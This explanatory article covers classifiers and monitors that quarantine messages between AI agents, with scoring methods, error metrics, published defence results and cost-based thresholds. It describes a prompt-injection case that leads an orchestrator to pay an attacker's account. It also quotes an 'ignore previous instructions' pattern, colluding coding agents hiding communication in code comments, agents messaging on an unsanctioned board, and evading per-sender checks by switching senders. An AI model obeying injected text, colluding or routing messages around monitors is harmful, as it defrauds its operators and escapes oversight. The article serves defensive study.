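# Filters that quarantine suspicious messages between AI agents: risk thresholds, false positives and the cost of blocking

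## Messages between AI agents and where a filter can stop them

An inspection classifier is a program or model that reads a message and outputs a risk score, a number for how suspicious the message looks. Companies that run teams of AI agents can put a classifier between the agents and quarantine any message whose score reaches a chosen threshold. A quarantined message is held in storage, undelivered, until a person or program releases or discards it. Email providers handle suspected spam in a similar way, but an AI agent can act on a message within seconds while nobody is watching, whereas a person reading email may hesitate over a strange message.

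An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Developers often divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator delegates tasks to subagents, which carry them out and report back. An inter-agent message is any text that one agent passes to another, including delegated tasks, reports, posts on a shared board and entries in shared memory. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing attacks and defences in such teams. According to the paper, a team in which an orchestrator directs narrowly specialised subagents closely matches deployed systems such as Magentic-One, Salesforce's Agentforce and Anthropic's multi-agent versions of Claude.

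Security specialists treat messages between agents as a weak point in their own right. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces a list of ten risks from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. Insecure inter-agent communication is seventh on the list. Eighth is cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated steps and does more damage as it goes. The announcement offers little evidence for these two entries, because it attaches a named example to six of the ten risks but not to either of these.

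### One message, from writing to action

Suppose a firm wants to buy a laboratory freezer and gives the job to two agents. The orchestrator can send email and make payments but has no browser, so the research agent reads web pages and reports back. Giving the research agent no way to spend money is a sensible precaution, because strangers write the pages it reads. But text from those pages can still reach the orchestrator through the research agent's report.

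The orchestrator asks the research agent to find the best offer under €9,000 and return the price, delivery time and payment details. The research agent opens a supplier's page, where an attacker has hidden an instruction for any AI assistant to give a different bank account, call it verified and add that a deposit is due today. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. It can work because a language model takes in its task and the page as one stretch of text, and may treat a sentence from the page as if the orchestrator had written it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls the general form of the attack agent goal hijack, in which malicious content changes an agent's objectives or how it reaches a decision.

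The research agent now writes its report, with the price, the delivery time and the attacker's account number. The software that connects the agents copies the report into the orchestrator's input. The orchestrator reads it and calls the payment tool, and the deposit leaves the account.

A check could inspect the web page before the research agent reads it, or the payment call before the bank receives it. A message filter inspects the report after the research agent writes it and before it enters the orchestrator's input. By then the evidence may be weaker. The hidden line on the page was recognizable as an order to a machine, but the report is an ordinary sentence about a deposit and may be worded exactly like a legitimate one.

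Tests often combine these checkpoints. The monitor in ORBIT submits every new message and every tool call to a second language model, then removes blocked messages from the conversation and stops blocked tool calls from running. If such a monitor lowers the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal), the improvement could come from either check, so the result alone does not show that inspecting messages reduced successful attacks.

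### Beside an agent, in a gateway or on a copy

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe where a filter can be placed relative to the flow of messages. A sidecar filter runs on the same host as one agent and intercepts the messages that agent sends and receives. A sidecar for the orchestrator would check the freezer report when it arrives, along with reports from any other subagent. A sidecar for the research agent would check the report when it is sent, but another subagent without a sidecar could still send the orchestrator something harmful. Covering the whole team requires one filter per agent, and Gosmar and Dahl warn that this may not be worthwhile for agents that are very small or that send and receive very many messages.

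A gateway is an intermediary that all messages must pass through. It gives the firm one set of rules and one log, and it filters a new subagent's messages as soon as the subagent joins. But every message has to wait for inspection, and an overloaded or broken gateway can hold up the whole team.

A listener subscribes to the traffic and gets a copy of each message while the original goes straight to the recipient, so it adds no delay. It also covers the whole team, so it can compare messages from different senders and detect coordinated behaviour that would not be visible in a single agent's traffic.

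Operators can combine the placements, for example with a gateway at the entrance and exit of the shared space, sidecars beside the agents that handle money, and a listener monitoring everything. But Gosmar and Dahl built and tested only a listener, so they compared the placements by reasoning about the designs, not by measuring them.

However accurate the listener is, it cannot quarantine a message before delivery, because it never holds the original. In the freezer example, the report reaches the orchestrator and the listener at about the same moment, and the orchestrator can send the money with one tool call. When Gosmar and Dahl ran a language model on a laptop as the inspector, it took several seconds per message, which may be long enough for a payment to go out before the verdict arrives.

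In their prototype, three agents plan a trip on a shared board, and one of them, the vendor, posts a message telling its readers to ignore their previous instructions. The listener raises an alarm, and a separate program, the Coordinator, quarantines the vendor and drops its later messages, but the hostile message is already on the board. Quarantine here means shutting out a sender rather than holding back a message. In the freezer example, it would shut out the research agent, whose other reports may be good, and leave the attacker's web page in place for the next agent that opens it.

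An alarm after delivery can still prompt the firm to stop the account number before it reaches a bookkeeping agent. If the payment service holds each transfer for an hour, a person who gets the alarm also has up to an hour to cancel the transfer, though this is possible only because of the delay.

Network engineers have long faced the same choice. According to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, monitored traffic must pass through an inline sensor, which is used mainly to block attacks. A passive sensor, the more common type, monitors a copy of the traffic. A summary of guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, in the *Information Security News mailing list archives* similarly distinguishes intrusion detection systems from intrusion prevention systems, which have all the same capabilities and can also try to stop an incident.

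### Where a bad message comes from

The same false account number could reach the orchestrator for four different reasons. In an injection, a hidden instruction on the supplier's page leads an otherwise sound research agent to repeat the attacker's number. A compromised research agent serves an attacker's goal from the start, perhaps because somebody has altered its instructions, so it can supply the number without reading a hostile page. In collusion, two or more agents work together against the team's purpose. For example, the research agent might give the number and an invoice-checking agent might confirm it. The research agent could also make an honest error, with no attacker involved, by misreading the page or making up a plausible account number.

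Researchers follow different conventions on whether to count an honest error as an attack. Gosmar and Dahl include 100 messages about false or invented facts among the 500 attacks in their test set, while Hagag and colleagues put failures without an attacker in a separate category. The choice affects comparisons between filters, because a filter can catch most hostile instructions and still be poor at spotting wrong numbers.

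### Counting a filter's decisions

A filter either flags a message or lets it pass, and the message is either an attack or legitimate, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below counts each outcome for 1,000 invented messages in the freezer firm. Twenty of them are attacks, and messages containing honest errors count as legitimate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 (caught) | 4 (missed) | 20 |
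| Legitimate messages | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (correctly delivered) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are attacks, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags:

recall = 16 / 20 = 80%

The false-negative rate is one minus recall, so 20% of the attacks get through. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter flags:

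false-positive rate = 49 / 980 = 5%

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are attacks:

precision = 16 / 65 ≈ 25%

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 49 false alarms. The false-positive rate divides them by all legitimate messages. Precision is the share of quarantined messages that are attacks, here 16 of 65. A vendor could therefore correctly advertise that the filter quarantines only one legitimate message in twenty, while an employee who reviews the quarantine correctly complains that three out of four messages in it are harmless.

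Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure of a filter when attacks are rare. The filter in the table correctly judges 16 attacks and 931 legitimate messages, for an accuracy of 94.7%. A filter that let every message through would stop no attacks but score 98%, because it would be correct on all 980 legitimate messages.

An attack that the filter misses can still fail. The orchestrator may compare the account number with an older invoice and refuse to pay, or the payment service may reject the transfer. Recall measures only the filter, while the attack success rate measures the whole team, including its other defences, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

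### Traffic that never reaches the filter

All these measures describe only the messages that the filter inspects. A message that reaches the orchestrator by another route does not appear in the table, even as a missed attack. The firm could therefore measure a recall of 80% and still lose money every week to attacks that bypass the filter.

A filter therefore works only on traffic that passes through it. The corresponding principle in computer security is complete mediation, which comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* words it as "Every access to every object must be checked". For a team of agents, the operator has to find every place where one agent can write and another can read, of which the official message channel is only the most obvious.

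In the freezer firm, the gateway might cover only reports. If both agents can open the same folder, the research agent can save the false account number in a file of supplier details, and the orchestrator can read it a week later. Hagag and colleagues include attacks of this kind in their framework. Some put hostile text into a shared memory or into the files of a code repository where several agents work. In one version, each agent that opens an infected file can spread the text through its own edits. In another test, colluding coding agents are told to communicate about their secret task only through code comments and README notes, the short explanatory files that accompany a program. A filter that inspects only addressed messages would miss all of this text.

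Shutting out a sender also works only if its messages pass through a check. Gosmar and Dahl describe the quarantine in their prototype as a soft control, because it depends on a check that the Coordinator's relay and the demonstration agents make before they publish. A sender that could post to the board without going through either would presumably escape the quarantine.

Agents can also communicate through channels their developers didn't intend. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A gateway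 on an official channel could not have quarantined any of this traffic, since none of it would have passed through the gateway.

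## How a message gets a risk score

The filter has to turn the text of each message it checks into a number. For example, the research agent's report on the freezer might include the line "The supplier has verified a new account and needs a deposit of €2,700 today." A filter could score that line in at least five ways. Each method relies on different evidence, so an attack that gets a low score from one may still get a high score from another.

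### Five scorers and one report

A text rule searches for fixed wording. Programmers usually write it as a regular expression, a search pattern that allows some variation. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype uses four such rules. One matches "ignore", "forget" or "disregard" when "rule", "instruction" or "previous" follows within 80 characters. Another matches terms for login details, such as "password" and "API key". The remaining two match phrases such as "developer mode" and the names of files that often hold secrets. A rule scores 1 if its pattern occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The line about the deposit scores 0 on all four because it contains only ordinary business language.

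A small trained classifier gets its settings from messages that people have already labelled as attacks or legitimate. In the simplest version, the program looks for certain words or phrases, gives each one a weight, and adds the weights to a starting value. It then converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose training produces a starting value of −3 and weights of 2 for "new account", 0.8 for "today" and 0.7 for "deposit". The line about the freezer contains all three, so z is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. A report that contains "deposit" but not the other two has a z of −2.3 and a score of about 0.09. Larger classifiers use a neural network to find the features, but many convert z to a score in the same way. Gosmar and Dahl mention lightweight classifiers as a possible addition to their rules but did not test one.

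A filter can also compare a message with labelled examples. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter finds the stored examples whose lists are closest to the new message's. If four of the five closest examples are attacks, the score could be 4/5, or 0.8. The operator can add a newly discovered attack to the store without retraining. But a report with a false account number means almost the same as a report with a genuine one, so its closest examples may include many legitimate messages.

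An LLM judge is a language model that receives the message and instructions for scoring it. In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, the judge reads the message and the conversation around it, then returns five risk scores between 0 and 1, for prompt injection, data theft, false or invented facts, misuse of tools, and identity attacks such as impersonation. A judge that receives the earlier conversation could give the deposit line a high score because the supplier's account has changed, even though no single word in the line is suspicious.

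The fifth kind of scorer measures how far a message departs from normal traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks. Gosmar and Dahl's behavioural check keeps a history for each sender. It flags a burst of more than eight messages in ten seconds, a message far longer than the sender's usual ones, and a message that repeats a four-word sequence found in at least two of the sender's earlier messages, if at least two of the four words carry some content. The freezer report would pass all three tests if the research agent had sent only a few messages, all about as long as this one. A check that compared content might flag the report because this agent rarely mentions deposits, but it would then also flag the first genuine message about a deposit.

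### When a score is a probability

An LLM judge generates a risk score the same way it generates any other text, so a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that a message has a 70% chance of being an attack. Calibration describes how closely the scores match how often messages are actually attacks. To measure it, an operator groups messages by score, has people check them, and compares the scores with the share of attacks in each group. The table shows an invented example.

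| Score | Messages | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| About 0.4 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| About 0.7 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| About 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

This filter is poorly calibrated, because only 30% of the messages scored 0.7 are attacks. But it ranks messages well, since the share of attacks rises with the score. The operator could recalibrate it by replacing each score with the share of attacks observed at that score, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3. The order of the messages would stay the same, and a threshold of 0.3 on the new scale would flag the same messages as a threshold of 0.7 on the old one. An operator can therefore use uncalibrated scores to hold back the most suspicious messages, but needs calibrated ones to weigh the chance of an attack against the money at stake.

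A filter that is well calibrated in a test can also become badly calibrated in use if attacks are rarer there, even if the individual messages look exactly like those in the test. Suppose half the test messages are attacks, and those scored 0.7 include seven attacks for every three legitimate messages. In the freezer firm, only 2% of messages are attacks, so attacks are 0.04 times as common as in the test and legitimate messages are 1.96 times as common. The seven attacks become 0.28 and the three legitimate messages become 5.88, which reduces the share of attacks at that score from 70% to about 4.5%.

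### The Sentinel Agents experiment

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Gosmar and Dahl tested their scorers on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The attacks included 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts at data theft, 100 messages about false or invented facts, 50 cases of tool misuse and 50 identity attacks. Grok 4.7, a language model from xAI, generated all the messages. Gosmar and Dahl chose a model from a different family than the judges so that neither judge would score its own text.

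The legitimate half is deliberately hard to tell from attacks. It includes authorised data exports, discussions of security flaws, and messages that quote an attack or use words such as "ignore" and "previous" for innocent reasons. Each message's label came from the instructions used to generate it. Two people then independently judged whether each message in a sample of 100 was an attack, and they agreed on 97. One matched the original labels in 98 cases and the other in 99, so mislabelled messages probably had little effect on the results.

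Gosmar and Dahl used two small models as judges, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and ran both on a laptop. They flagged a message if its prompt-injection score was at least 0.70 or any of the other four scores was at least 0.50. They set these thresholds before the test and used the same ones for both models.

Gemma flagged 419 of the 500 attacks, a recall of 83.8%, and 57 of the 500 legitimate messages, a false-positive rate of 11.4%. Qwen3 flagged far fewer of each, 217 attacks (43.4%) and 11 legitimate messages (2.2%). The 95% confidence intervals for the false-positive rates, 8.7% to 14.5% for Gemma and 1.0% to 3.4% for Qwen3, don't overlap, so the difference is larger than chance would explain.

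Gemma's performance varied with the type of attack. It flagged all 100 attempts at data theft and 47 of the 50 cases of tool misuse, but only 160 of the 200 prompt injections and 68 of the 100 messages about false or invented facts. Without the messages about false or invented facts, Gemma's recall rises to 351 out of 400, or about 88%. Gemma was better at detecting attacks than at categorizing them. It flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks but put only 8 in the right category. An operator therefore could not rely on these categories to choose a response to each type of attack, such as changing passwords after an identity attack.

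### Moving the thresholds

Qwen3's low recall could mean that it failed to recognise many attacks, or that it scored attacks higher than legitimate messages but still below the thresholds of 0.70 or 0.50. To find out, Gosmar and Dahl split the messages in half, chose new thresholds on the development half and tested them on the held-out half. They kept messages from the same conversation in the same half.

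For each message, they divided each of the five scores by its original threshold and kept the largest ratio. A prompt-injection score of 0.45, for example, gives 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. The filter flags a message if its largest ratio is at least τ (tau). With τ at 1, the filter applies the original thresholds, so a message whose largest ratio is 0.64 passes. Lowering τ lowers all five thresholds in proportion.

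The best setting for Qwen3 on the development half was a τ of 0.60, which lowered the thresholds from 0.70 to 0.42 and from 0.50 to 0.30. The filter would now flag the message in the example. On the held-out half, recall rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, or from 106 to 184 of the 267 attacks. The false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%, or from 4 to 10 of the 244 legitimate messages. The new rate is a rough estimate because there were so few false alarms, and its confidence interval runs from 2.0% to 6.8%.

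Most of the gap between the models therefore came from how they used the scale. Gemma gained little from the same procedure, which raised its recall on the held-out half from 85.0% to 89.5% but also raised its false-positive rate from 9.8% to 13.9%. Part of the gap remained, because Gemma still had better precision than Qwen3 at almost every level of recall. Comparing two models at one shared threshold can thus make the more cautious scorer look much worse than it is.

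Gosmar and Dahl call this procedure calibration, but it only chooses a cut-off. It doesn't turn the scores into probabilities, and their results do not show what share of messages scored 0.42 are attacks. They also chose τ to maximise F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 doesn't measure the cost of a missed attack or a false alarm. A firm that could lose €9,000 to a single bad message might prefer a lower threshold than the one with the best F1.

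### Joining detectors

The simplest way to combine several detectors is with "or", which flags a message if any detector flags it. Gosmar and Dahl combined their rules, the behavioural check and a judge this way. They also tried a cascade, in which two of the four rules can flag a message on their own and the judge decides on all other messages. Those two rules match phrases such as "developer mode" and the names of sensitive files. The table gives the results at the original thresholds.

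| Detectors | Attacks flagged, of 500 | Legitimate messages flagged, of 500 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules alone | 130 | 50 | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemma alone | 419 | 57 | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemma, joined by "or" | 419 | 84 | 83.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemma, cascade | 419 | 57 | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3 alone | 217 | 11 | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3, joined by "or" | 276 | 58 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
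| Qwen3, cascade | 232 | 23 | 46.4% | 4.6% |

Combining Gemma and the rules with "or", which flags a message if either does, added 27 false positives and no detections compared with Gemma alone. Gemma had already flagged all 130 attacks that matched a rule. But it had correctly passed 27 of the 50 legitimate messages that matched a rule, and "or" flagged those too. For example, a message that quotes an attack to warn colleagues could match a rule even if Gemma recognised it as harmless.

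Combining the detectors helped Qwen3 more, because it had missed many obvious attacks. The rules and the behavioural check caught 59 attacks that Qwen3 had let through, but they also added 47 false alarms. Lowering Qwen3's thresholds looks like a much better tradeoff, although Gosmar and Dahl tested this on only half of the messages.

The opposite approach is to flag a message only if the rules and the judge both flag it. With Gemma, this cut false positives to 23, but recall fell to 26% because the rules missed every attack that Gosmar and Dahl classed as medium or hard.

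The cascade removed all 27 of the extra false positives that "or" had caused for Gemma. The two rules also decided 89 of the 1,000 messages without a call to the judge. Gosmar and Dahl describe these rules as high-precision, but the Qwen3 results are a reason for some caution. With Qwen3 as the judge, the cascade caught 15 more attacks than Qwen3 alone but added 12 false positives, so at least 12 of the 89 messages that the rules flagged were legitimate. These messages added no false positives with Gemma only because Gemma flagged them itself.

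### Why repeated questions set off the behavioural check

Nearly all the conversations in the main test contain a single message, so the behavioural check had little history to analyse. Gosmar and Dahl therefore built a second set of 100 conversations, each 7 to 12 messages long. In the hostile half, one sender probed repeatedly for information or posted a burst of messages, the requests escalated gradually, or the attacker switched between senders. The legitimate half contained 25 long conversations and 25 in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question.

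The check flagged 40 of the 50 hostile conversations. It also flagged all 25 conversations with legitimate repeated questions, and none of the other legitimate ones, because it looks for repeated strings of words regardless of what the sender is requesting. If the freezer firm's orchestrator asks "What is the delivery time for this model?" about three suppliers in turn, the third request will set off the check, just as a third attempt to obtain a password would.

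The only hostile conversations the check missed were the ten in which the attacker switched senders. The check keeps a separate history for each sender, so an attacker who spreads questions over several senders can avoid forming a pattern in any one history. The text rules caught these ten and produced no false alarms, but they missed all the repeated probing and all the bursts. When a flag from either the rules or the check was enough, the two together caught all 50 hostile conversations but still flagged the same 25 legitimate ones as the check alone. Gosmar and Dahl suggest passing the behavioural signal to the judge as extra evidence, which sounds sensible, but they did not run a judge on this set.

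### What the delay means for blocking

The rules and the behavioural check each took less than a tenth of a millisecond for almost every message. On the same laptop, Gemma averaged 9.47 seconds and Qwen3 averaged 5.60 seconds, so a gateway using either as a judge would delay every message by about that long.

If the freezer team exchanged 40 messages one after another, Gemma would add more than six minutes to the job. The laptop handled only one message at a time, so it could inspect about 380 an hour. If a team sent messages faster than that, a queue would build up and each message would wait longer than the one before. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that a judge at this speed is suitable for monitoring interactive traffic but not for blocking it. The cascade would help only slightly, since more than nine in ten messages would still need the judge.

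That conclusion applies to a laptop, and faster hardware or a smaller model would shorten the wait. An operator could also block selectively, since a ten-second delay is hard to accept for every exchange between two agents but matters little before a firm pays thousands of euros to a new account.

### How far the Sentinel results carry over

Synthetic messages could make the judges look better than they are. A language model wrote both the attacks and the legitimate messages, and its style may make them easier for another language model to tell apart. The rules may look worse than they would on real traffic, because Gosmar and Dahl put the rules' trigger phrases into many legitimate messages and designed the tool-misuse attacks so that no rule would match them. These legitimate messages were unusually difficult to classify, so false-positive rates could be lower in ordinary work.

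The experiment also covers only part of what a filter between agents must do, since it includes no collusion and the judges could not look anything up when assessing factual claims. A judge with no access to the supplier's records has little chance of recognising one wrong digit in an account number. Gosmar and Dahl used a single prompt and two small models, and they ran Qwen3 only once. A firm could reuse their method for choosing thresholds, but it would need messages from its own agents to set the values.

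### SAIGuard: simulating a message's effect

Unlike a judge, which scores a message's content, the SAIGuard filter (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the effect the message might have on the team. It inspects the message before delivery, so it can hold the message back.

Suppose the freezer firm adds a bookkeeping agent that receives messages from the orchestrator. SAIGuard represents the team as a graph, with agents as points and communication channels as links. An embedding model turns each agent's role, memory, tools and past exchanges into a list of numbers. When the research agent's report reaches the orchestrator, the same model turns it into numbers, and SAIGuard adds them to the orchestrator's list. The other agents get zeros in those positions because they have not received the report.

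A graph neural network then estimates how the report's influence would spread. Each layer of the network updates every agent's list using the lists of the agents linked to it, which roughly imitates one round of messages. Shi and colleagues use two layers, so the report can affect the numbers for agents up to two links away. SAIGuard doesn't run the agents during this simulation, so it can estimate that the orchestrator's state would change, but it doesn't predict that the orchestrator would call the payment tool.

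The network also combines all the agents' lists into one that describes the whole team. Shi and colleagues included this step because of a small pilot study with six agents. After an attack on one agent, no single agent's state differed from normal by more than 3%, but the combined state differed by almost 52%. A filter that checked only the recipient's state could have missed the attack.

SAIGuard determines what is normal with a decoder, a network trained to reproduce the lists from attack-free runs. The decoder should reproduce unfamiliar patterns much less accurately than familiar ones. The risk score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the simulated list and the decoder's version of it. SAIGuard computes one error for each agent and one for the whole team, and flags the message if any error exceeds its threshold.

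### Setting SAIGuard's threshold

The thresholds come from the errors that the decoder makes on attack-free runs. SAIGuard first finds the median error. It then measures how far each error lies from that median and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The formula is:

threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve. The coefficient k sets how unusual a message must be before SAIGuard flags it. Shi and colleagues set k to 3 by default.

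Suppose nine attack-free errors are 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.30. The median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.01, so a k of 3 gives a threshold of about 0.144. If SAIGuard used the mean plus three standard deviations instead, the 0.30 value would raise the threshold to about 0.31, and an attack with an error of 0.25 would pass. The median is much less sensitive to a few odd runs in the training data.

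Shi and colleagues tested values of k from 1 to 6 and found that performance was most stable between 2 and 4. Lower values caused too many false alarms, and higher values let more attacks through. In the invented example, a k of 1 would lower the threshold to about 0.115, so the filter would flag the harmless message that scored 0.12 as well as the one that scored 0.30.

On a bell curve, about one value in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, but setting k to 3 does not give SAIGuard that false-positive rate. Squared errors cannot fall below zero and often include some very large values, so they may not follow a bell curve. In a team of eight agents, each message can also exceed any of nine thresholds, one for each agent and one for the team.

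### What SAIGuard achieved

SAIGuard had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 99.0% on PoisonRAG, a test in which attackers plant misleading information in what the agents retrieve. Shi and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate. Precision alone cannot replace it, because precision also depends on how common attacks are, and three of the eight agents in the standard set-up were attackers.

Removing the simulation of messages spreading through the team lowered SAIGuard's F1 from 98.7% to 96.0%. Without it, SAIGuard still detected most of these attacks by comparing the agents' states with normal ones. Replacing the median-based threshold with one based on a bell curve lowered F1 to 97.9%.

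Shi and colleagues then measured how often attacks succeeded against teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model. The table compares SAIGuard with no defence and with XG-Guard, the strongest rival on average, which looks for suspicious agents after they have responded. In communication hijacking, an attacker changes a message on its way between two agents.

| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
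|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Communication hijacking | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

SAIGuard outperformed XG-Guard mainly against memory poisoning and tool attacks, and did only slightly better against prompt injection. Average task accuracy was 63.8% without a defence, 80.1% with XG-Guard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. A task counted as correct if at least half the agents gave the right answer.

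These results also depend on what SAIGuard did after it flagged something. In attacks on individual agents, it replaced the malicious prompt with a benign one, which a real firm would often not have ready. In hijacking attacks, it asked the original sender to write the message again. The accuracy figures come from teams under attack, where removing an attack can raise accuracy even if some legitimate messages are blocked, so they do not show how much SAIGuard would disrupt a team that nobody was attacking.

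SAIGuard may also have trouble when legitimate work changes. If the freezer firm starts buying from foreign suppliers, reports about customs duties may differ from anything in the attack-free runs and produce large errors. An attacker's report that closely resembles a normal one could produce a small error. The PoisonRAG result is encouraging because those attacks used misleading information as well as open commands, but the benchmark does not cover every way of imitating legitimate work.

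### Scoring agents instead of messages

Other filters use a similar graph to find agents that have gone wrong. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) treats each agent in each round of discussion as a separate point in the graph. It tries to reconstruct the agents' replies and the links between agents, and gives a high score to any agent whose replies or links it reconstructs badly. It removes the agent with the highest score before the next round.

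In one example, four agents disagreed about the answer to a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent after the first round and an agent with an invented claim after the second. The remaining two agreed on the correct answer. Removing agents suits a debate in which several agents answer the same question. It is less suitable for the freezer firm, where removing the research agent would leave no agent to read web pages.

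In tests with four agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, GUARDIAN's detection rate ranged from 66.9% to 94.7%, depending on the dataset and the type of error. Each round scores 1 if the agent GUARDIAN picks out is faulty and 0 if it isn't, and the detection rate is the average of these scores, with more weight on early rounds. This differs from recall because a round with two faulty agents still scores 1 if GUARDIAN finds only one of them. The paper gives no false-positive rate, so it does not show how often GUARDIAN would remove a sound agent from a team without a faulty one.

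*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes agents that an attacker controls from "infected" agents, which the controlled agents have misled. If a compromised research agent sends the false account number and the bookkeeping agent starts repeating it, the bookkeeping agent is infected. Shutting out the research agent would not stop the number from spreading.

INFA-Guard learns from labelled examples, unlike SAIGuard, which trains only on attack-free runs. For each agent, it estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It also uses the links between agents, because an infected agent must have received the false information from somewhere. If an agent looks infected but all its neighbours look sound, INFA-Guard rechecks its labels for that agent and its neighbours. Finally, it replaces attackers with copies of a sound agent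 and rewrites the replies of infected agents.

In teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard reduced the attack success rate after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1% for attacks through tools, and from 38.3% to 6.1% for poisoned memory. It was less effective against prompt injections in a set of common-sense questions, where the rate fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. These rates are the share of agents that behave maliciously or give wrong answers, so they are not directly comparable with rates based on the number of successful attacks.

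INFA-Guard also needs at least one round of dialogue before it can identify a threat. That may be soon enough to stop a false claim from winning a long debate, but in the freezer firm, the orchestrator could read the report and send the deposit during that first round.

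## Choosing the threshold when attacks are rare

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also quarantines more legitimate messages. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common attacks are. A threshold that works well in a test where half the messages are attacks can be a poor choice for a team that receives one attack in every hundred messages.

### What each mistake costs

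Suppose a filter gives the research agent's report a calibrated probability p of being an attack. If the filter delivers the report, the firm pays the cost of a miss, C_M, with probability p. If the filter holds the report back, the firm pays the cost of a false hold, C_F, with probability 1 − p. Holding is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

which is the same as

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

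Suppose a false hold costs the freezer firm €30 in staff time and delay, and a miss costs it the €2,700 deposit. The filter should then hold any report with more than a 30 / 2,730, or about 1.1%, chance of being an attack, even if the report is 98% likely to be legitimate. If the firm delivered 100 reports with that 98% likelihood, it would lose two deposits on average, or €5,400. If it held all 100, the 98 false holds would cost €2,940.

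The rule comes from cost-sensitive learning, the part of machine learning that deals with mistakes of unequal cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version, in which correct decisions can also cost or earn something. One of his examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank x, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. With these values, the bank should refuse the payment when the probability of fraud is at least

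(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

This comes to about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. The same reasoning supports using more than one threshold in a filter between agents. The freezer firm might use a threshold of 1.1% for any report with a new bank account. If a false delivery date would cost it only €100, the threshold for reports about delivery dates would be 30 / 130, or 23%.

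The cost of a miss should account for attacks that fail after delivery. If the orchestrator refuses to pay in half of missed attacks, the average miss costs €1,350 and the threshold rises to about 2.2%.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, a mistake he found in a public dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table charges the bank 1 for turning away a good customer and nothing for turning away a bad one, although no money changes hands in either case. The freezer firm would make a similar mistake if it counted €2,700 as saved whenever the filter caught an attack and as lost whenever it missed one. This would count the same deposit twice and set the threshold at about half its correct value.

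### How spam filters set their thresholds

In email, by contrast, a false positive usually costs more than a miss, because losing a genuine message is worse than deleting an advertisement by hand. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues define λ (lambda) as the cost of blocking a legitimate message divided by the cost of letting a spam message through. Their threshold is λ / (1 + λ), which equals C_F / (C_F + C_M).

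They chose λ according to what happens to a blocked message. The table shows three cases, the last of which comes from a companion paper, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues.

| What the filter does with suspected spam | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |
| Returns it and asks the sender to use a private address | 9 | 0.9 |
| Marks it but leaves it in the mailbox | 1 | 0.5 |

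Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a filter at all three thresholds on 2,893 messages. Of these, 481 were spam and the rest came from a moderated mailing list for linguists. To measure whether the filter was worth using, they divided the cost of having no filter by the cost of having one:

total cost ratio = spam messages / (λ × legitimate messages blocked + spam messages missed)

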